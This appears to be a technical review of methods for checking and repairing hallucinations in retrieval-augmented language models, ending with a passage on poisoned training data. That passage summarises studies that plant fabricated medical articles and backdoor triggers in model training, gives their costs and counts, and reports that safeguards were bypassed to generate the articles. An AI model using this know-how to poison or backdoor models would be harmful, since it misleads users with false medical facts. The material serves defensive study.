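When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these states. Earlier probes for hallucination used the states of the generator itself, so changing the generator made the probe useless, and developers could not probe a model whose internals its owner keeps closed. The Grounding Probe of Rathmayr and colleagues instead uses a second model, the observer, which receives the finished answer as text and generates nothing. It works in four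 steps:

1. The observer processes the retrieved passages, the question and the answer in a single pass, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens.
2. The system takes the hidden states from a middle layer and averages them over the tokens of the answer. The result is one vector of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the observer. The system discards the states for the passages and the question, because good and bad answers to the same question share them.
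3. It rescales each number by its average and spread in the training data, then compresses the vector to 512 numbers, x, which capture the main ways in which the training examples differ.
4. Logistic regression turns x into a probability:

P(hallucinated | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b.

The training data are 15,090 RAGTruth answers. An answer counts as hallucinated if human annotators marked any part of it as unsupported. With so few examples and so many numbers per example, a probe can memorise the data. Without the compression step, the probe on the largest observer scored 0.9995 on its training answers and 0.80 on new ones. With compression, it scored 0.89 on new ones. A stronger penalty on large weights works about as well, because it also limits how closely the probe can fit its training data.

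Using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08, and using a single token instead of an average lowered it by at least 0.07.

On 2,700 test answers, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.879 and 0.894 with four different observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters. It took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer, nearly all of it spent on the observer's pass. The larger LettuceDetect scored 0.864 on the same answers. A weighted average of the two scores (45% LettuceDetect, 55% probe) reached 0.924, and equal weights did almost as well. The two tools seem to catch different errors. On summaries, for example, the probe scored 0.84 and LettuceDetect 0.75, while LettuceDetect was slightly better on descriptions of structured data.

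The probe also outperformed asking the same observer model directly for a verdict, by at least 0.166. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information that the model's verdict does not. This is plausible, but they tested only one untuned prompt on whole answers, and Bouke's result suggests that a better-designed judge would close much of the gap.

The main figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors perform, as the researchers acknowledge. The six generators hallucinate at very different rates, from 9% to 56% of answers, so a detector can raise its score just by ranking answers from the weaker models as more suspect. When AUROC is calculated separately for each generator and then averaged, it is 0.857 for the probe and 0.896 for the combination. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two generators that hallucinate in about 10% of answers, the probe's F1 at the default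 cut-off is only about 0.40, so a developer with a good generator would have to set a new cut-off.

One probe worked across all six generators. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered its score by at most about 0.02, although all six generators date from 2023. The probe transferred less well to different material. On another benchmark, HaluEval, it scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Each probe also works only with its own observer, layer and numerical precision. An accidental mismatch in precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

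A Grounding Probe gives one score for the whole answer, so it cannot show that "full pay" is the problem. Like other checks of whether the sources support an answer, it will probably accept one that repeats a planted page.

### How far a sentence depends on the context

A different test removes the evidence and measures what changes. If the handbook is the reason for the words "16 weeks", a language model should find those words much less likely without the handbook. Bouke measures this with a scoring model, which need not be the generator. For a sentence y and retrieved text c, the score is

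gap(y) = average over tokens t of [log p(y_t with c) − log p(y_t without c)],

where each probability also takes account of the earlier words of the answer. Suppose the average log-probability of "Parental leave is 16 weeks" is −0.4 with the handbook and −1.6 without it. The gap is 1.2, which suggests that the sentence depends on the handbook. If "You can split it into two blocks" has −1.5 and −1.7, the gap is only 0.2, and the detector flags it.

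The basic test takes two passes of the scoring model and no training. Removing the chunks of retrieved text one at a time takes more passes but also shows which chunk matters most for each sentence. Three people graded the chosen chunk for 120 supported sentences. They judged that it fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

Bouke tested this method and several others on the same sentences from three benchmarks. TofuEval consists of meeting summaries. RAGBench consists of short answers to factual questions, and Bouke had to truncate about a quarter of its contexts. The figures are AUROCs for single sentences.

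| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment classifier | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| AlignScore | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| MiniCheck | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Language model as judge | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Gap, with a scoring model of 14 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The version of the gap that needs the least computation uses a much smaller scoring model. It reached 0.72 on RAGTruth with about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. MiniCheck is clearly more accurate and needs less than twice as much computation as that, so the gap is mainly useful to people who have no suitable trained classifier. Bouke recommends using the gap to choose which sentences a person should review, and advises against using it to block answers automatically.

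The test makes two kinds of mistake. An invented sentence that stays close to the topic can pass, because removing the page can make it less likely. A sentence that the page fully supports can look unsupported if the scoring model learned the fact in training, because removing the page then hardly changes the sentence's likelihood. Bouke suggests this as a reason for the poor result on RAGBench.

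### Citations to pages that the model did not use

A page can support a claim without being its source. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested whether checkers can tell when an answer came from the model's memory rather than the cited passage.

To find out where an answer came from, the researchers took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original. When one altered passage gave 1967 as the year of the first iPhone, the model answered 1967. When another gave a false starting date for the Seljuk Empire, the model still answered 1037 and cited the passages.

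Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims carried a citation. The share of claims from memory depends on how implausible the false date is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date was wrong by two to five years and 16.3% when it was wrong by more than a century. The test therefore partly measures a sensible refusal to believe absurd dates.

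Abbas and colleagues then ran four entailment classifiers on the claims. The average AUROC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing. With one model, they also tried giving the classifier only the cited passage, but that did not help.

In ordinary use, the model's memory and the page usually agree, and when they do, an entailment checker can't tell which one the model used. If the handbook gives 16 weeks and the model had also learned 16 weeks, the claim is "16 weeks" and the page supports it either way. The checker receives only the claim and the page, which are identical in both cases, so even a more accurate checker would have to return the same verdict.

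This does not explain the experiment's results, though, because the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory, and a good entailment checker should have detected that. For one model, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the value in the answer, while 96.5% of the cited answers from context did. Yet the classifier gave the answers from memory a slightly higher average entailment score, 0.33 against 0.21. The classifiers therefore also failed at checking entailment. One likely reason is that a single changed date has little effect on the score when the rest of the sentence matches the passage. The classifiers may also have favoured the true dates because those dates appeared in their training data. A stronger checker might well detect these contradictions, but it still could not tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passage when the two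 agree.

A page that independently agrees with the model's memory is some evidence that the claim is true, unless both go back to the same source. Abbas and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they say that a passage cannot confirm a claim it agrees with but did not produce. Citing such a page is still misleading about how the system works, and a developer who sees a correct citation may wrongly conclude that the assistant will follow the handbook when the policy changes.

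Comparing probabilities with and without the passages, as in Bouke's test, did better, with an average AUROC of 0.79 when measured at the disputed value. But it mostly detects what the model already knew, and a model can know a fact without relying on it. Of the 220 claims for which one model could produce the original value without any passages, it followed the edited passage in 191. Even among the most suspicious claims, at most 45% of the flags were right, so Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to act on.

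### Formal rules

A checker can also compare an answer with logical rules. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that does this, and released it generally in August 2025 with AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Before anyone asks a question, the service turns a source document, such as a staff handbook, into a set of variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* happens to use parental leave as an example:

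(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the assistant replies that they are eligible. The check has two steps:

1. Translation: several language models separately turn the exchange into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). The share of models that agree is the confidence score. If it is below the developer's threshold, the service reports the translation as ambiguous.
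2. Validation: a solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, compares the claim with the rules.

If R stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, the main verdicts amount to:

- Valid: R and P together imply C.
- Invalid: R and P together rule out C.
- Satisfiable: R and P allow both C and its opposite.
- Impossible: R and P cannot all be true.

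The answer to this employee is valid. If the employee had not mentioned working full-time, the verdict would be satisfiable, and the service would return one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. The rule gives a sufficient condition for eligibility but does not exclude anybody. So if the assistant wrongly tells an employee with six months of service that they are eligible, the verdict is satisfiable, not invalid, unless the policy contains another rule for that case.

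The solver's reasoning is exact, but AWS warns that the language models may make mistakes in the translation before it, and that vague descriptions of the variables make mistakes more likely. For example, if the description of tenureMonths doesn't explain that two years means 24 months, the models may not fill in the value. A valid verdict covers only claims for which the policy has variables. The policy would probably have no variable for the claim that an employee can split the leave into two blocks, so the service would list that claim as untranslated and could still call the rest of the answer valid.

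AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The service supports only US English, adds delay, and gives no protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will process. It only reports its findings, so the developer's software has to block or rewrite the answer. AWS also advises financial firms that automated reasoning cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit subjective decisions.

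This approach has the advantage of not taking its evidence from the search, as does a medical checker that looks up claims in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. A planted page that gives 6 weeks of leave cannot change a rule that the service extracted earlier from the true handbook. But if the handbook was already wrong, the rule is wrong too, and the solver will prove that a false answer is valid under that rule.

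### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google document

All three companies also offer a check that compares an answer with supplied text. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes separate scores for grounding and relevance. If the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan and the user asks about Japan, "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but gets a low relevance score. The developer sets a minimum for each score and chooses whether the service blocks answers that fall below it or only reports them.

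Amazon's default version lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. A newer version allows for both, so the two versions can score the same answer differently. By default, Amazon's other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, skip text that the developer has marked only as a grounding source. The developer must add a second label to have them scan retrieved pages.

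In 2024, Microsoft described the model behind its check as a language model fine-tuned to label claims as entailed, refuted or neutral. Microsoft built it because the earlier practice of prompting a general model had missed too many ungrounded claims. According to Microsoft's documentation, a fast mode returns only a yes or no, and another mode explains its verdicts. Developers can choose settings for medical or general text, and for summaries or question answering. The service works best in English.

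Google Cloud's check accepts up to 200 reference texts of 10,000 characters each, and Google recommends splitting long documents. It can return a score for each claim as well as for the whole answer. Developers can attach labels, such as the author's name, which affect the result. For example, if a text labeled with Wikipedia as its author states that Toronto is the capital of Ontario, a claim that attributes the statement to Wikipedia counts as grounded, while one that attributes it to the government of Ontario is less well grounded.

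A related Google service writes answers from supplied text. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* explains that the service treats this text as factual and that the model "doesn't check the authenticity" of it.

### Evidence consulted and errors missed

The table lists errors that each kind of checker can miss even when it works as its designers intended.

| Kind of checker | Evidence consulted | Errors it can miss |
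|---|---|---|
| Entailment or span classifier | The supplied passages | False claims that a false passage supports; one wrong detail in a sentence that otherwise matches; fluent paraphrases of things the source never said |
| Language model as judge | The supplied passages, plus whatever the judge learned in training | False claims that a false passage supports; unsupported claims that match the judge's own knowledge |
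| Agreement between samples | Other answers to the same question | Any error that the generator repeats, whether it comes from a planted page, from training or from a consistent misreading |
| Probe on an observer model | The supplied passages, as the observer's hidden states represent them | False claims that a false passage supports; errors in kinds of text that the training data lacked |
| Test of dependence on the context | The change in a scoring model's probabilities when the passages are removed | False claims taken from a false passage; inventions that stick closely to the topic |
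| Formal rules | Rules extracted in advance from a source document | Claims for which the policy has no variable; claims that the language models translate wrongly; false claims that follow from a wrong rule |

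## How much does the stage reduce hallucination?

The errors a checker misses and the correct claims it wrongly flags limit how much the stage can reduce hallucination. In one 2026 study, a checking stage cut wrong chemical formulas from 22% to 4%. In a study of medical answers, checking removed a third of the errors, by a rough estimate. Models that rarely erred gained almost nothing, and some of their correct answers became wrong.

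### How often leading models are wrong

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from an internal benchmark that the announcement does not describe, so it is unclear whether the models could search the web.

The figures also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra's rate dropped to 2% on launch day and later returned to 4.2%, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers complained that the system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, does not give the number of test items.

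OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test, on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use, so the test is useful mainly for comparing models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol.

OpenAI reported that an older model, GPT-5.2, gave incorrect information in 10.9% of responses without web browsing and 5.8% with it. Search therefore removed nearly half of the incorrect responses before any separate check. Counting errors by claim instead of by response also gives a much lower rate, 0.8% for GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's figures.

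When models answer from memory, their error rate depends partly on how willing they are to guess. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on such questions, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) similarly reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the tested models at recalling facts but 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it should have admitted ignorance. So even a very knowledgeable model can make many errors that a checking stage would need to catch.

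### Looking facts up in a database

The largest reduction comes from chemistry, where a checker can often look up the right answer. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) gave four models 528 prompts about molecules and crystals. A program extracted values from the answers, such as a compound's molecular formula, and compared them with public databases. If a value failed the check, the program gave the model the database's value and prompted it again.

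Among answers that gave a formula, the error rate fell from 22% to 4% after correction. Nearly all of the improvement came from two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B (46% to 1%) and DeepSeek v4 Pro (20% to 2%). The changes for Claude Sonnet 5 (10% to 8%) and GPT-5.5 (1% to 0%) were not statistically significant. Before correction, the models made no errors on the best-known compounds but got 58% of the formulas wrong for the most recent compounds.

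Polat and colleagues prove a formula for the error that remains after a check-and-repair stage. In the notation used here, it is

remaining error = h(1 − rq) + (1 − h)fd,

where:

- h is the share of claims that are bad before the check;
- r is the checker's recall;
- q is the share of flagged bad claims that the repair fixes;
- f is the checker's false-alarm rate;
- d is the share of wrongly flagged good claims that the repair turns into errors.

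The first term covers bad claims that the checker misses or the repair fails to fix, and the second covers good claims that the stage spoils. For molecular formulas, h was 0.22, r was 0.82 and q was 0.97, so the first term is 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

Depending on the kind of value, the checker caught 19% to 94% of errors, and repair fixed 80% to 97% of the errors caught. Polat and colleagues conclude that detection is the bottleneck. The checker caught the smallest share, 19%, for formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, and the error rate there fell only from 31% to 24%.

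They then tried to raise that recall with a second detector, which flagged a value if repeated samples from the model disagreed. Recall rose to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The detector flagged nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's formation energies, including 94% of the correct ones. It also supplied no database value, so the model had to try again, and only 46% of the regenerated answers were right. Detection therefore limits accuracy only if the checker can also supply the right answer. Several of the checkers described earlier, such as probes and agreement between samples, give only a warning.

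Recall can also fall sharply for trivial reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and the stage corrected none of these errors because the extraction program could not read the subscript characters in the model's formulas.

Correcting a fact does not always correct the answer that depends on it. On 52 tasks, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula, checking only the looked-up values changed accuracy from 83% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the flags concerned incidental values that the answer did not use. Accuracy rose to 90% when a check on the final calculated result was added. For the staff assistant, checking only looked-up values would be like checking the 16 weeks of leave but not the return date that the assistant calculates from it.

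### Checking medical answers

Medical guidelines are harder to check against than a table of formulas, because a claim may be true only for some patients. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres et al., 2026) tested a stage that checks an answer claim by claim. GPT-4o wrote an answer from retrieved guideline passages and split it into claims, usually about seven. It then checked each claim against newly retrieved passages and rewrote the false ones, for up to three rounds. The baseline was the same answer before checking, so the study measures what the stage adds to ordinary retrieval.

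People with medical training compared the answers before and after.

| Question set | Questions | Recall | Precision | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, also used to tune the prompts | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a tumour board | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

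Over all 215 questions, that comes to about 41 improved answers and 9 worsened ones. Vladika and colleagues suggest that the tumour-board cases gained most because no guideline passage answers them directly, which leaves more to correct. But one supervised rater judged those cases, while four blinded raters judged the second set, where the gain was much smaller.

The paper's abstract reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, which MedGemma, a medical model, achieved on the 50 tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50%, 38% and 25% of hallucinations on the three cancer sets. All of these percentages are unreliable because hallucinations made up only 1% or 2% of GPT-4o's claims, so each set contained very few.

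The researchers also compared their stage with self-refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without looking anything up, on a benchmark that scores answers against a list of medical criteria. Fact-checking raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by 4.4 points, while self-refine raised it by 0.8. GPT-4o gained more from self-refine (2.9 points) than from fact-checking (1.1), and for three Gemini models there was no significant difference. In the chemistry study, by contrast, self-criticism without tools changed formula errors by at most one percentage point and raised formation-energy errors from 31% to 38%. One likely explanation is that a model rereading its answer can notice a missing recommendation and add it, which earns points on the medical benchmark, but cannot produce a number it never learned.

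Masimov and colleagues report a much larger reduction from their cardiology pipeline, though part of it comes from how they counted. They ran 160 questions three times through each of four search settings, producing 1,920 answers. On the first pass, the checker marked 606 claims as refuted. A manual audit found that 284 of these, fewer than half, contradicted the guideline. Another 235 agreed with it, and the other 87 either matched another source or followed a different version of the guideline.

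After correction, 32 answers (1.7%) still contained genuine errors that the checker flagged. The reported reduction of roughly an order of magnitude is based on comparing 284 claims with 32 answers. Those answers contained 49 bad claims, so the number of bad claims fell about sixfold.

Even that leaves out the errors the checker accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. Adding those errors to the counts before and after checking gives a fall from 736 to 501, a reduction of about a third. The estimate of 452 could be anywhere from 95 to 963, which would put the reduction between 62% and 19%. This calculation is rough, but it is fairer than the tenfold claim.

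Low recall explains most of the difference. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations confirmed in the audit. This estimate is probably too high, because the audit covered only questions where at least one run had flagged something. Combining the flags from three runs raised recall to between 71% and 80%. Each run costs less than two cents, but combining runs presumably produces more false alarms.

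Better retrieval also helped. The checker caught 78 hallucinated claims with small passages restricted to the right section of the right guideline, compared with 63 with large, unrestricted passages. Precision rose from 45% to 51%.

### The cost of false alarms

If half of a checker's flags are wrong, its effect on good claims matters as much as its effect on bad ones. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) provide the numbers needed to work out both effects in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 test answers from RAGTruth, the benchmark used earlier to compare checkers. The researchers then split the flagged answers into claims and had a language model judge each claim against its source.

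They could match 6,921 claims with the human annotations, which marked 1,206 as bad. The checker flagged 2,584 claims, of which 1,035 were bad and 1,549 were good. In the terms of the formula:

- h = 1,206 / 6,921 = 0.174
- r = 1,035 / 1,206 = 0.858
- f = 1,549 / 5,715 = 0.271

Precision was 1,035 / 2,584, or 0.401. "Bad" here means ungrounded, not necessarily false.

The study did not measure q or d, so the values below are only illustrative. Suppose rewriting fixes 80% of the bad claims it receives (q = 0.8) and spoils 5% of the good ones (d = 0.05). Then

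remaining error = 0.174 × (1 − 0.858 × 0.8) + 0.826 × 0.271 × 0.05 ≈ 0.055 + 0.011 = 6.6%.

The stage would cut the error rate from 17.4% to 6.6%. If rewriting instead spoils half of the good claims it receives (d = 0.5), the second term grows to 0.112 and the error rate falls only to 16.7%, even though the checker still catches 86% of the bad claims.

The formula also gives a break-even point. If P is the checker's precision, repair lowers the error rate only if

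Pq > (1 − P)d.

With P = 0.401 and q = 0.8, the stage breaks even at d = 0.53. Whether it helps depends on precision and the quality of the rewriting. Recall does not appear in this condition, so it affects only how much the stage helps.

Other studies suggest realistic values. In the cardiology audit, 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations (64%) were fully corrected, and 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted (20%) ended up as errors. At those rates, the remaining error in the example would be 12.3%. In the medical study by Vladika and colleagues, GPT-4o turned none of the wrongly flagged claims into errors in three question sets and 17% in the fourth. Gemma 3, MedGemma and Llama 3 turned 30% to 50% into errors, though each model had few wrongly flagged claims to rewrite. A value of 0.5 is therefore pessimistic but not unrealistic.

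The best cut-off for the checker also depends on d. Mulakkayala and colleagues report results for several cut-offs, where a higher cut-off means that the checker demands more support and flags more claims. Applying the formula to three of them, still with q = 0.8, gives:

| Cut-off | Recall | Precision | Remaining error, d = 0.05 | Remaining error, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 78.9% | 46.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
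| 0.50 | 85.8% | 40.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.90 | 91.0% | 33.1% | 6.3% | 20.7% |

A stricter checker is slightly better if rewriting is careful, but the strictest setting makes the answers worse than no check at all if rewriting is careless. Vladika and colleagues designed their prompts for high recall. Adding worked examples raised recall from 44% to 78% and lowered precision from 95% to 61%. They accepted the lower precision because the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms, which makes sense only if d is small.

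A more accurate generator is harder to improve because the checker has more correct claims to spoil. If a generator got only 1% of its claims wrong, the same checker, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would raise the error rate to 1.7% at q = 0.8 and d = 0.05. Polat and colleagues saw a similar effect in a test on 35 physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both got every constant right without help, but got 97% and 94% right, respectively, with the checking stage. The drop was not statistically significant. The researchers traced it to false alarms, and it disappeared when they corrected an outdated reference value.

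Reference data can cause false alarms even when it is accurate. In the same study, a simple check flagged 116 answers about band gaps, an electronic property of materials. Of those answers, 107 were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database held calculated ones, which tend to be lower. Changing the correct answers to match the database would have replaced measurements with less accurate numbers.

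### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Rewriting is only one way to act on a flag. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three:

1. Delete the flagged claim.
2. Replace it with the closest fragment of the source, or delete it if that fragment fails a further check.
3. Have a language model rewrite it, and fall back on replacing or deleting if the new version fails.

The further check rejects any text with numbers, dates or names that the source lacks, and runs the original checker again. In one example, a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison, according to the source, and the answer adds that she was arrested on March 26. Deleting the claim removes the possible 15-year prison term along with the unsupported date. Rewriting it produces "She could face 15 years in prison."

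Three language models then judged whether each of the 916 answers still contained a hallucination. The table shows how many percentage points lower the share of answers judged to contain one was than for the untouched answers.

| Action | Claims kept | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
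| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the actions in the same order but differed widely on the size of the effect, so the order is much better established than any of the numbers. Gemma still found hallucinations in 98% of the answers after rewriting. Before any repair, the judges also flagged 74% to 98% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

Deletion scores better on this measure partly because a shorter answer has fewer places for an error. If the stage deleted all 2,584 flagged claims, 171 of the remaining 4,337 would be bad, an error rate of 3.9%. That is lower than rewriting achieves in the examples above, but the stage would also have deleted 1,549 good claims, more than a quarter of all the good ones. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a pipeline can look arbitrarily good on a hallucination score by deleting more of each answer.

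The rewriting option also deleted many claims. Of 3,014 flagged claims, including some that the researchers could not match with the annotations, it rewrote 913, replaced 459 and deleted the other 1,642.

The amount of text kept is also a poor measure of its quality. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual. The replacement option swapped this for a source sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The stage counted the new sentence as kept content, although it doesn't describe the ambiance.

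The annotators had marked 176 of the 916 answers as clean, but the stage edited 83.5% of those. On average, deletion left 75% of their text and rewriting left 90%. Some of the edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but low precision suggests that many were needless. The study did not test usefulness, so it is not yet known whether readers prefer the edited answers.

The first detector also missed 203 bad answers, so they never reached the stage. These results cover only the answers sent for repair, and the reduction across all 2,700 answers would be smaller.

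### Refusals and delay

A system can also lose correct answers without deleting anything. Polat and colleagues compared their stage, which intervened only after a failed check, with a system that supplied the right database facts with every question. When wrong formulas and answers without a usable formula were both counted as failures, the system with their stage failed 25% of the time and the other failed 43% of the time. Most of the difference came from phrasing. In 65% of the answers without a usable formula, the text contained the correct formula, but in a form that the extraction program could not connect to the compound.

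The models produced real refusals when the researchers replaced the perfect lookup with a realistic search. For crystals and formation energies, the search often returned nothing or the wrong form of the material, and the models declined to give a value 56% to 59% of the time. The staff assistant might likewise refuse to state the length of parental leave if its search returned only the page on sick pay.

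The extra work varies widely between designs. The stage used by Vladika and colleagues needs about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer, which adds cost and waiting time. The chemistry stage needs about 1.75 times as many model calls as answering without a check, because it calls the model again only when a check fails. Repeated rounds are particularly slow because each must wait for the previous one to finish.

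### When to regenerate or abstain

Generating several answers and selecting one sometimes works better than correcting a single answer. Polat and colleagues had each model answer eight times and selected one answer. For formation energy, 21% of the stated values were wrong with this method, compared with 24% with correction, and fewer answers lacked a usable value. They explain that a model may have learned a value but recall it unreliably, so the right number turns up among eight attempts. For an obscure molecular formula that the model never learned, all eight attempts are likely to be wrong, and only outside information helps. Generating eight answers also takes about eight times as much computation as generating one.

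Whether to withhold a flagged claim depends on how much worse a false claim is than no claim. Suppose showing a correct claim is worth 1, showing a false one costs C, and showing nothing is worth 0. Then withholding a flagged claim beats rewriting it if

C > [Pq + (1 − P)(1 − d)] / [P(1 − q) + (1 − P)d].

The numerator is the share of flagged claims that are correct after rewriting, and the denominator is the share that are false. With the precision from the repair study and q = 0.8, withholding is better when C is above about 8 for d = 0.05, or about 1.6 for d = 0.5. For a wrong drug dose, C would be above both thresholds. For a detail about the office car park, an assistant with a careful rewriting step should probably rewrite.

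A system can also send claims to a human reviewer, if it can choose the right ones. Masimov and colleagues had a second, stronger model re-examine 300 claims that their checker had accepted. It disputed 11, and the doctor judged 3 of those 11 to be wrong, compared with 2 of 89 claims drawn at random from the rest. The numbers are small, but a reviewer with limited time should probably start with the claims on which two checkers disagree.

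## Can the stage catch errors that come from poisoned training data?

A checking stage can catch errors from poisoned training data if its evidence does not come from that data. In the best-known test on such errors, the checker caught 91.9% of harmful medical passages but, judging by the published figures, also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

### Planting false medical articles

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles in the style of research papers. An article might deny that a treatment works or play down its risks. They got around OpenAI's safeguards with little effort, and 50,000 articles of about 600 tokens each cost less than $100.

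The researchers then trained their own models with these articles mixed into the data. The models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which the false articles made up 0.5% or 1%. The models with 4 billion parameters were trained on 104.7 billion tokens, and the lowest share of false articles was 0.001%. That is about a million tokens, or about 1,700 articles, which would cost under $4 at the same price.

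To measure the damage, researchers gave each model the opening of a sentence, such as a medical term followed by "treatment", and people judged whether the continuation was harmful. Even with only 0.001% of its training data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model produced significantly more harmful text than a model trained on clean data. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase at 4.8%. The review calls the prompts adversarial, but they contained no trigger or trick, so an ordinary user could get the same errors.

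The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five standard medical benchmarks, according to a passage from the study that TechSpot quotes. This is probably because the benchmarks include exam questions from across medicine, while the attack changed what the models wrote about a few chosen topics. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, expect tests of multi-step clinical reasoning to expose more poisoned models, though they argue this rather than show it experimentally.

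### How little poison is enough

An attacker may need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If this pattern continues, larger training sets make the attack easier, because the attacker has more places to plant the same number of documents.

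These documents created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. In this case the model wrote gibberish rather than false facts. A falsehood that appears without a trigger might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives later safety training. A 2026 review, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, states that 100 to 500 samples can backdoor health care systems whatever the size of the dataset, but that range is not a safe estimate for false medical facts. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's general performance on clean text, by contrast, worsens as the poisoned share of the data grows.

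The attacker also has to get the text into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted under ordinary web pages:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments;
- 71.9% of planted comments survived the step that extracts text from the page;
- 5.5% of the resulting documents survived the filters that remove poor training text.

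Multiplying these gives a success rate of about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage.

Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.001% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the planted company 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the difference was only 2.3 points. Finished products may therefore be less vulnerable than the models Alber and colleagues tested, which had no such tuning. But this result may not extend to medical facts or to larger models.

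Developers can also introduce poison later, when they update a model with new text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) found that further training on plausible misinformation changed more than 55% of responses from correct to false at poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, without lowering overall performance. Inspecting the finished model is not yet a reliable alternative to checking its output. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested inspection methods on roughly 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, and none found every backdoor.

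### Looking up each statement in a medical graph

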